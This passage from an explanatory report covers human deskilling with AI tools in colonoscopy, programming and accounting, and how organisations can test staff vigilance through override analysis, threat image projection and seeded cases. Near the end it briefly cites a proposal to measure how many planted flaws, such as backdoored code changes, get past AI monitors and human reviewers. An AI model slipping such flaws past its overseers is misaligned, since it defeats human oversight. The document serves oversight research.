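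After the AI was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether it was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared roughly three months before the introduction with three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre because the doctors were still getting used to the software.

| Examinations | Found at least one adenoma | Share |
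|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the fall was real, an adenoma was found in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 people examined without AI. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 and 0.063 per examination).

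A comment in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the study showed that AI still spots more cancers overall. But the study mainly counted adenomas. The doctors found these more often with AI than without it in the same months, but they had found them most often before the AI was introduced.

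### Why the fall may have another cause

The researchers did not randomise doctors to AI exposure, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

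The patients may also have differed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The share of men rose, however, which should have raised detection. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

Some of the fall could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls. Rates fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men.

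The result with AI is also puzzling. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If only unaided skill had changed in Poland, the detection rate with AI should have been higher than the original 28.4%. It was slightly lower, though chance could explain that difference. Perhaps a change in the patients or the pace of work made adenomas harder to find, with or without AI.

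The researchers suggest a different explanation. In many trials, the same doctors work both with and without AI. If exposure to AI weakens their unaided work, these trials exaggerate the benefit of AI. The Polish figures are consistent with both explanations.

### The letters and a later trial

The journal published several letters about the study. In one with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to reading the study as a reason to retreat from AI. They prefer the term "skill reallocation". If software helps a doctor spot growths, the doctor may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about each growth. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the software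 is missing or misleading.

That is a fair point about what the study measured, but missed adenomas can still be harmful. A doctor who has shifted her effort elsewhere will find fewer adenomas when she works without AI, unless she can shift it back.

Levartovsky and Kopylov worried more about trainees. They cited an experiment in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less over the bowel wall and more often mistook normal tissue for a growth. A trainee who learns to look for the software's marks may never learn to search for growths herself. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

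*Augmentation or erosion* searched for direct evidence on skill after exposure to medical AI and found only the Polish study. In a later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one growth of five millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

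| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did significantly better with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before it was introduced, so the trial found no lasting loss or gain.

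The Norwegian finding conflicts with the Polish study less directly than it may seem to, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling could wear off once the AI is gone. If so, the danger is greatest where a tool is usually on and occasionally off, as it would be for most organisations that had an outage.

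The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the interval around the result includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase and would normally have improved, so an unchanged rate could hide slower learning. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

Two other studies are more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe one by Okumura's group in which detection without AI held steady over three years, although the experience gained in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. The study compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could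 have strongly affected the result.

These studies show that deskilling in colonoscopy is a real possibility, but they do not give a reliable estimate of its size. Organisations should plan for it without assuming that everyone who uses AI is losing skill.

### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

Evidence on never-skilling is stronger in one respect, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn something new with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

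Anthropic, which supported the research, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. However, all 26 people in that group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. People working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. This probably taught them how the library fails, which a reviewer of AI-written code needs to know.

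Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had no obvious reason to want this result. The company describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what they remembered a month later. It also doesn't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

### Which uses of the assistant preserved learning

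Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted those with AI by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
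| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The four people who had the assistant fix errors were the slowest and learned the least.

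But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and stronger programmers may have asked better questions. Each row has only two to seven people, so the individual scores mean little. The comparison between asking for understanding and asking for answers is more useful, and other experiments support it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate results but harmed later unaided work, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

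AI can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying scored higher on a later test without it, and a smaller advantage remained after a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that the gains were concentrated among students who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their advantage once they could no longer use it.

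An employer can't tell from finished work which of these two kinds of user produced it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people did less well afterwards without AI than their results with it suggested. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker players may have been more likely to ask.

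People may practise differently when they know they will be tested without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers on a website that does not restrict AI. Programmers whose style of practice suggested AI use improved more slowly, except those on the rosters for contests that prohibit AI. The paper's explanation is that qualifying for such contests selects people who use AI to support their practice and filters out those who use it to avoid practising.

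### Two years without a missing step

When managers at a Finnish company with nearly 1,000 employees withdrew its accountants' software, the accountants discovered that they had lost skills (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*). The program calculated depreciation, the yearly fall in the value of things such as buildings and machines. Finnish rules allow a company to report different depreciation figures in its accounts and its tax return, and the program tracked the difference and filled in the tax forms.

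In 2015 the company replaced the old program with a general accounting system that did much less. The accountants noticed only later that the balance sheets did not add up. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences for two years. The old program had done this without the accountants realising it was necessary, so they had neither done it themselves nor asked for the function in the new system.

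One accountant in the office had once done the work by hand but had forgotten how (deskilling). Another had started with the program and never learned (never-skilling). Both had trusted the program because neither they nor the tax office had noticed any mistakes.

The firm had taken some sensible precautions. According to *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a fuller study of the same firm, the program could explain its calculations, and one accountant attended outside courses and taught the others. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, and one recalled tuning out during the training because the program already knew the rules. The colleague who kept up was unhappy about the withdrawal and left soon afterwards, with much of the remaining expertise.

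The others regained their competence by studying the regulations, rebuilding the old tax forms in a spreadsheet and writing manuals for one another. They also took courses and paid the old program's supplier for advice on the hardest cases. Their manager disliked the extra work but valued that somebody could now tell whether a figure made sense.

This was conventional software, and the account of the lost skills relies on the memories of a few staff. It is still a useful warning about reliable tools. The accountants had no reason to practise during seven years of correct output, although they remained legally responsible for the figures.

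### Which skills can go

In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen argues that organisations have to let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation, and that the problem arises when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar point by comparison with calculators and autopilots.

Professionals can also learn from tools. With AI Consult in Kenya, the share of visits with a red alert on the officer's first attempt fell from 45% to 35%, and the first attempt comes before the software's advice on that point. But the officers knew the software was monitoring them, and they may partly have learned to write notes that avoided alerts. Their work after the software was removed would be a better test of what they had learned.

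A skill seems safe to lose if the tool's failures are obvious, another tool or person can take over, and nobody needs the skill to check something else. A structural engineer can probably forget how to do long division, but not how to estimate the force on a wall by hand, because that lets her notice when a computer analysis is badly wrong, as the one for Sleipner A was. The accountants could do without typing figures into tax forms, but they still needed to know which figures had to be there.

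A decision about whether professionals need to keep a skill should also cover the duties that depend on it. If a hospital decides that its radiologists no longer need to find small lung nodules unaided, it should stop treating their signatures as a check on the software's nodule detection and pay for another check.

### What practice costs

Unaided practice on real cases can harm the people in those cases. In the earlier example of alarms, staff with a well-functioning tool caught 88.5 of 100 harms, while unaided staff caught 70. If staff do 10% of their work without the tool, the cost is:

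extra missed harms = 0.10 × (88.5 − 70) = 1.85 per 100

Making 10% of work tool-free would therefore leave about 1.9 more people unnoticed in every 100 at risk, so the practice has to prevent at least that many misses elsewhere. Suppose that without it, staff would catch two instead of three of the ten harms the tool doesn't flag, and 60 instead of 70 of every 100 harms during outages, which affect 2% of cases. Preserving the skill would then prevent about 1.2 misses per 100, fewer than the practice causes. Making 5% of work tool-free would cause about 0.9 extra misses per 100, so it would do more good than harm if it preserved the skill equally well.

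An unaided first reading avoids most of this drawback, because the tool still checks the case afterwards. Suppose staff find 70 of 100 harms themselves, and the tool flags 90 of the 100. Of the 30 harms staff missed, the tool will flag 27 if its misses are unrelated to theirs, and as few as 20 if staff also missed every harm it missed. If staff act on 95% of those flags, the total comes to between 89 and about 96, at least as good as the 88.5 when only the tool raises alarms. This assumes that the first search is careful and that staff don't drop correct findings afterwards.

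| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided first reading, then the tool | Every case gives practice; effect on long-term skill not shown by the studies here | About 57 to 92 seconds a case in the diagnostic trial described earlier |
| Tool-free sessions on real cases | Proposed in the letters; the Polish results give reason for doubt | About 1.9 more missed harms per 100 if 10% of work is tool-free |
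| Simulation with old cases | Short practice with feedback helped volunteers search for rare targets | Staff time, but no risk to patients or claimants |
| Protected training for newcomers | The programmers' trial supports it; the colonoscopy studies of trainees found no harm from AI | Slower work and more of a supervisor's time |

The Polish study complicates the case for tool-free sessions. After the AI software was introduced, doctors performed 648 of 1,382 examinations (47%) with it off. That is far more tool-free work than any employer is likely to schedule, yet their unaided detection still fell. Either the fall had another cause, or working without the tool is not enough to preserve the skill.

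A lack of feedback could be part of the explanation. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma on a day without AI usually doesn't find out, so she gets no chance to correct how she searches. Simulation can show people straight away what they missed, and it can include harms they might otherwise see only once in several years. But it is less realistic than real work, and people may try harder because they know it is practice.

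### A practice schedule

None of these studies compared schedules, so any timetable is partly guesswork. For common harms, professionals could start by reading a random tenth of their cases before consulting the tool. Someone who sees 20 cases a day would do this for two of them, which takes two to three minutes. If the organisation already asks people to answer before seeing the tool's output, they get this practice on every case.

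Professionals need simulations to practise noticing rare harms, because ordinary work won't provide enough examples. Ten radiologists could each spend an hour a month reading 20 old films without the software, then go through the answers together, for a total of ten staff hours a month. A monthly session seems prudent because the possible decline in Poland appeared within about three months. The set should include the 80-year-old woman's film, among films with nothing wrong with the bones.

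Newcomers need more unaided practice. A trainee could read her first few hundred films with a supervisor but without the software, and begin to use it once her results reach an agreed standard. Her feedback should come from later scans, confirmed diagnoses or an expert's review, because learning from the software's answers could teach her its mistakes. Once she has reached the standard, she can ask a language model to explain a finding or question her reasoning, but she should attempt a diagnosis before asking for one.

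Asking people not to use a tool may not stop them. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, about 25% to 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, despite explicit warnings in one pilot. The Polish centres avoided this because their equipment switched the AI on and off automatically. Employers should have the AI switched off automatically during practice, and give trainees enough time that working unaided doesn't put them behind their colleagues.

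At least two people should remain fully able to do any task that could cause serious harm, so that the skill isn't lost when one employee leaves. Once a year, they could work through a few cases by hand from start to finish and write down every step the software normally performs. If the Finnish firm had done this before the withdrawal, it would probably have discovered the missing allocations two years earlier.

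## Testing in use whether people still notice

An organisation can test its tool, train its staff and give them enough time, and still not know whether they notice the harms the tool misses. Its ordinary records won't show this. Staff may rarely override the tool because it is very good or because they have stopped checking it, and nobody records a harm that both the tool and the reviewer miss.

### Reading an override rate

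Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, analysed 117,063 scans from an American hospital system that had introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the software's positive findings in the first year and 12 to 13% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right or begun to defer to it, but the researchers can't tell which. The researchers add that fear of liability could also have pushed radiologists towards agreement.

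The same override rate can also result from opposite habits. The software recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the image it had picked out. Radiologists who did this for about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of the software's positive findings. Agreement was 81% both for those who did it for 8% of alerts and for those who did it for 45%. The researchers suggest that the 8% group was bypassing the alerts while the 45% group was examining them closely.

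An organisation can learn more by separating overrides where the tool was right from those where it was wrong. For example, a colleague who sees neither the tool's answer nor the professional's could reread every overridden case and a random sample of the others. The organisation should also count cases where the professional rejects the tool's finding separately from cases where the professional reports something the tool did not. Radiologists and software agreed on 96.7% of the scans, but mostly because neither reported a clot. When the software did report one, radiologists disagreed about 16% of the time.

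Rereading a random sample is a poor way to find harms that both the tool and the professional have missed. Suppose a radiology department reads 3,000 films a month, 1% contain a harm, and the tool misses one harm in ten. The tool then misses a harm in one film in 1,000. If radiologists notice 80% of the harms it misses, one film in 5,000 contains a harm that nobody has seen, and if they notice 60%, one in 2,500 does. Someone who rereads 100 films a month would find such a harm in about 2% of months when radiologists notice 80%, and in about 4% when they notice 60%.

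### An audit that flatters the tool

The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, advises British hospitals to monitor the people, the process and the product. Its sample audit for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, compares the software's findings with the radiologists' reports, and an expert settles any disagreements. If the software and the radiologist both classify the lung as normal, the audit counts the software as right.

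This makes the software look better when radiologists miss more cases. Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung, and the software flags 90 of them. The radiologists confirm all 90. If they also find eight of the other ten, the audit includes 98 cases, and the software's measured sensitivity is 90/98, or 92%. If they become complacent and find only four, the figure rises to 90/94, or 96%, and if they find none, it rises to 100%.

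The guidance does recommend using pathology results or the patient's final outcome where possible, which would avoid much of this. Its example of a warning sign is a rise in disagreement between radiologists and software from 3% to 8% over two audits. Complacency would instead make disagreement fall, so a department should investigate a marked change in either direction.

### Time, outcomes, complaints and staff reports

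Review time is most informative when it is too short for a real review, like the 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna. Longer times are ambiguous. AuntMinnie reports that readers in the Nottingham mammography pilot took 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks from the AI and 25 seconds over cases with none, but they may have spent the extra time working through the marks. Averages can also mislead. In the study of lung scans, radiologists who moved the cursor over the AI's image finished their reports about 26 minutes sooner on average, but the median difference was 1.4 minutes.

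Later outcomes can reveal harms that everyone missed, as interval cancers do in breast screening, but they take time and are available only for some patients. Of 35,896 patients in the lung study, 3.8% had another scan within 30 days. Where radiologists had first diagnosed a clot and the software had not, neither the radiologist nor the software found a clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. This doesn't prove that the first diagnoses were wrong, because treatment may have dissolved the clots.

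As with wrong benefit debts, a low number of complaints or appeals is not evidence of safety. The 80-year-old woman with the rib fractures may be unable to complain because she depends on the person who broke her ribs to make phone calls for her.

Staff can explain problems that the numbers don't show, such as an alert that appears after the decision. They are less reliable judges of their own checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed defects because they ran generic checks that could not reveal them. Asking staff which of the tool's mistakes they caught this month is more useful than asking whether they are confident. If the tool is wrong on 5% of cases, someone who reviews 1,000 cases should have encountered about 50 mistakes.

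*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends looking at near-miss reports, how often staff escalate a case, and whether reviewers could change the outcome. The last would have exposed Robodebt, where staff noticed the error but couldn't stop it.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have the same problem in an extreme form, because a screener may work for years without seeing a real bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require it.

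The system typically adds a fake threat to 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses the button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows her whether it was fake. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without it, since the bag might also contain a real threat. If not, colleagues search the bag. The system records each hit and miss.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of those items. A screener whose detection rate for projected threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But projected threats were easier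 to find than real ones, so a screener who detects 90% of projected threats may not catch 90% of real bombs.

Judging an individual takes many events. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill instead of chance. About 100 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 where results affect individuals. They found that a standard formula predicted well how reliability grows with a longer test:

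new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the present reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. Doubling the test from 100 events to 200 raises its reliability from 0.7 to 2 × 0.7 / 1.7, or 0.82. The number of events needed to reach 0.7 rose over the four years as screeners' scores approached the maximum and differed less. In the last half-year, it was 189.

### What seeding does to detection

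The average score at the airport rose over those four years, but nobody can say how much of the rise came from better detection. Screeners may have come to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of them every year. Some images also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found visible flaws in about one image in six, such as a bomb at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The effect on scores was small, and they estimate that without the misaligned images, screeners would have missed 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%.

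Some experimental evidence suggests that seeing more targets helps. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes two studies, one of baggage screeners and one of specialists who examine cervical cells for cancer. In both, a burst of cases with many targets and immediate feedback made people better at telling targets from harmless cases, including in the ordinary cases that followed. But such effects can wear off within a few dozen cases.

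Chen and Howe tried to prolong the effect by adding targets throughout. Volunteers searched noisy images either alone, with extra targets that raised the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%, or in pairs, without the extra targets. The workload was the same. With the extra targets, people found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell images with a target from those without did not convincingly improve, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The volunteers were not radiologists, and hardly any workplace would seed at such a rate, but it seems safest to use seeding to measure how well people notice targets and not to rely on it to improve their performance.

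Screeners may also assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected threat. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep doing covert tests, which also cover hand searches and pat-downs.

### Seeding in other work

The best medical example is the experiment described earlier, in which researchers slipped known cancers into radiologists' ordinary work. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case, and the marks from the detection software then in use appeared on the images as usual. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) suggest in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* that hospitals could use the method for routine audits.

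Most other examples are trials or proposals. For *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives, and they disputed 10% of the correct ratings. In software, Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands was similar. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure how many planted flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, get past both automated monitors and human reviewers.

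Few hospitals seem to monitor staff and tool together routinely. *Treat AI like a resident*, a page by the imaging equipment seller GE HealthCare, cites interviews with 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe. The most common method they described was comparing the AI's output with the final report by hand, which has the weakness explained above. Penda's clinics in Kenya went further by tracking how often officers left a red alert unresolved, but this doesn't measure harms for which the software raised no alert.

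### How many cases it takes

Suppose the department with 3,000 films a month wants to know whether its radiologists still notice 80% of the harms the tool misses, or whether this has fallen to 60%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The usual approximation gives the number of harms it needs:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 29

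The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The department would investigate if radiologists missed ten or more of the 29. They would miss that many just under 5% of the time if they still noticed 80%, and about 79% of the time if they noticed only 60%.

The tool misses a harm once in 1,000 films, so the department would need 29,000 ordinary films, or nearly ten months, to collect 29 missed harms. Someone would also have to discover later which films contained them. With seeded films, the department can run the test in a month.

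Even if radiologists catch all 100 seeded harms, their true miss rate could still be about 3%, because radiologists who miss 3% of such harms have roughly a 5% chance of catching all 100 (0.97^100).

Seeding also makes the tool look less reliable than it is. With 29 seeded harms added to the three that occur naturally, staff see a harm the tool missed about once every 95 films instead of once every 1,000. They may search harder as a result, which is good for patients, but the score then applies only while the seeding continues.

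### Choosing and containing the seeded cases

The department should use complete old films rather than paste fractures into a current patient's image. It should run each film through the software and display the output unchanged. Some films should contain harms the software misses, and the 80-year-old woman's would be a good one. The department should also include about as many films without harms as with them. Otherwise, radiologists could learn that any film with an old date contains a harm, and the department couldn't count false alarms.

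*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that seeded errors test only whether staff notice the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Ideas for new kinds can come from incident reports, other hospitals, and an outsider asked each quarter to suggest a harm the staff would not expect.

Some failures happen before the case reaches the reviewer. In an illustrative case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a radiographer saw bleeding on a child's brain scan but told nobody, assuming the software would flag it. The software was not meant for children, and the report came hours late. Adding a test film to the radiologist's list would not show whether radiographers speak up, so a hospital also needs occasional exercises that start when the patient arrives.

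No seeded case may affect a real patient, claimant or product. Evans and colleagues gave their films fictitious names and numbers, blocked them from official reports, and told the radiologist that a case was seeded only when she tried to file an abnormal finding. A hospital would also need someone on the ward to take the call if a radiologist phones about a fictitious patient. A benefits office could use files with no real address or bank account and block any letter generated from them. A software team could keep seeded flaws in a copy of the code that its systems can't release, even if the reviewer approves it. At the end of each day, somebody should check that every seeded case has been removed.

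Staff should know that seeding takes place, roughly how often, who sees the results and what consequences the results may have, but not which cases are seeded. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study gave written consent. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but a hospital would rarely have enough data to do this fairly. If ten radiologists share 29 seeded harms a month, each sees about 35 a year and would take almost three years to see 100. The hospital should therefore report results for the team as a whole, and a radiologist who misses a seeded case should see it again with an explanation.

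### After an update

*From Benchmark to Bedside* (Digital Medicine Society, 2026) notes that regulatory approval describes a tool's performance at one point in time. The tool or the equipment that feeds it may change afterwards. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site that upgraded the software on its mammography machines without changing the AI. The AI then flagged nearly half of all examinations, three times as many as before, until the site adjusted the threshold. In another case, an update to the AI changed the number of lung nodules it reported on 80% of scans. For about 20% of patients, the new size measurements differed enough to alter their follow-up care.

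The hospital would detect both changes by running a fixed set of a few hundred past cases through the old and new versions before switching. This takes little of the radiologists' time, except where the versions disagree. The hospital should then repeat the seeded test, because staff who have learned where the old version fails may look in the wrong places. It should also check the seeded films, because if the new version marks a fracture that the old one missed, that film no longer tests whether anyone notices an unmarked fracture.

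### A schedule and a stopping rule

For the department with 3,000 films a month, the schedule could look like this:

| When | What to check | What calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 29 seeded harms that the tool misses, with as many harmless films | Ten or more missed: repeat with 29 new ones within two weeks |
| Monthly | Overrides in each direction, median review time, staff reports | A marked change either way: reread the cases |
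| Quarterly | Later diagnoses and complaints | A serious harm that both missed: search for similar cases |
| Before and after an update | Old cases in both versions, then a new seeded test | Differences beyond a limit set in advance: keep the old version or switch the tool off |

The second round matters because the test repeats every month. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, a department whose staff notice harm as well as before has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it acts only after two failed rounds in a row, the chance drops to about 3%.

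A tool that fails two rounds may still be worth keeping. Suppose radiologists working alone find 80 of 100 harms. The tool flags 90, and they act on 95% of those flags, catching 85.5 harms. If they notice only six of the ten unflagged harms, they still catch 91.5 in total, so suspending the tool would leave more people unprotected. It would be better to hide the output until the radiologist has recorded her own findings, then test again.

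The answer changes if the harms the tool misses are more serious. If each counts five times as much as any other harm, radiologists working alone score 0.8 × 90 + 5 × 0.8 × 10 = 112. With the tool, they score 85.5 plus 50 times the share of unflagged harms they notice. The two scores are equal when radiologists notice 53% of the unflagged harms. Under this weighting, the department would suspend the tool if radiologists missed 28 or more of the 58 harms in the two rounds.

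A department should not wait for a seeded test before acting if the tool's alarm rate suddenly triples, or if one injury reveals a fault that could affect other patients. A named person needs the power to switch the tool off the same day, and the department needs a plan for working without it. A screening programme that had cut its reading by 44%, as in the MASAI trial, would have almost 80% more reading to do from the day it suspended the software.
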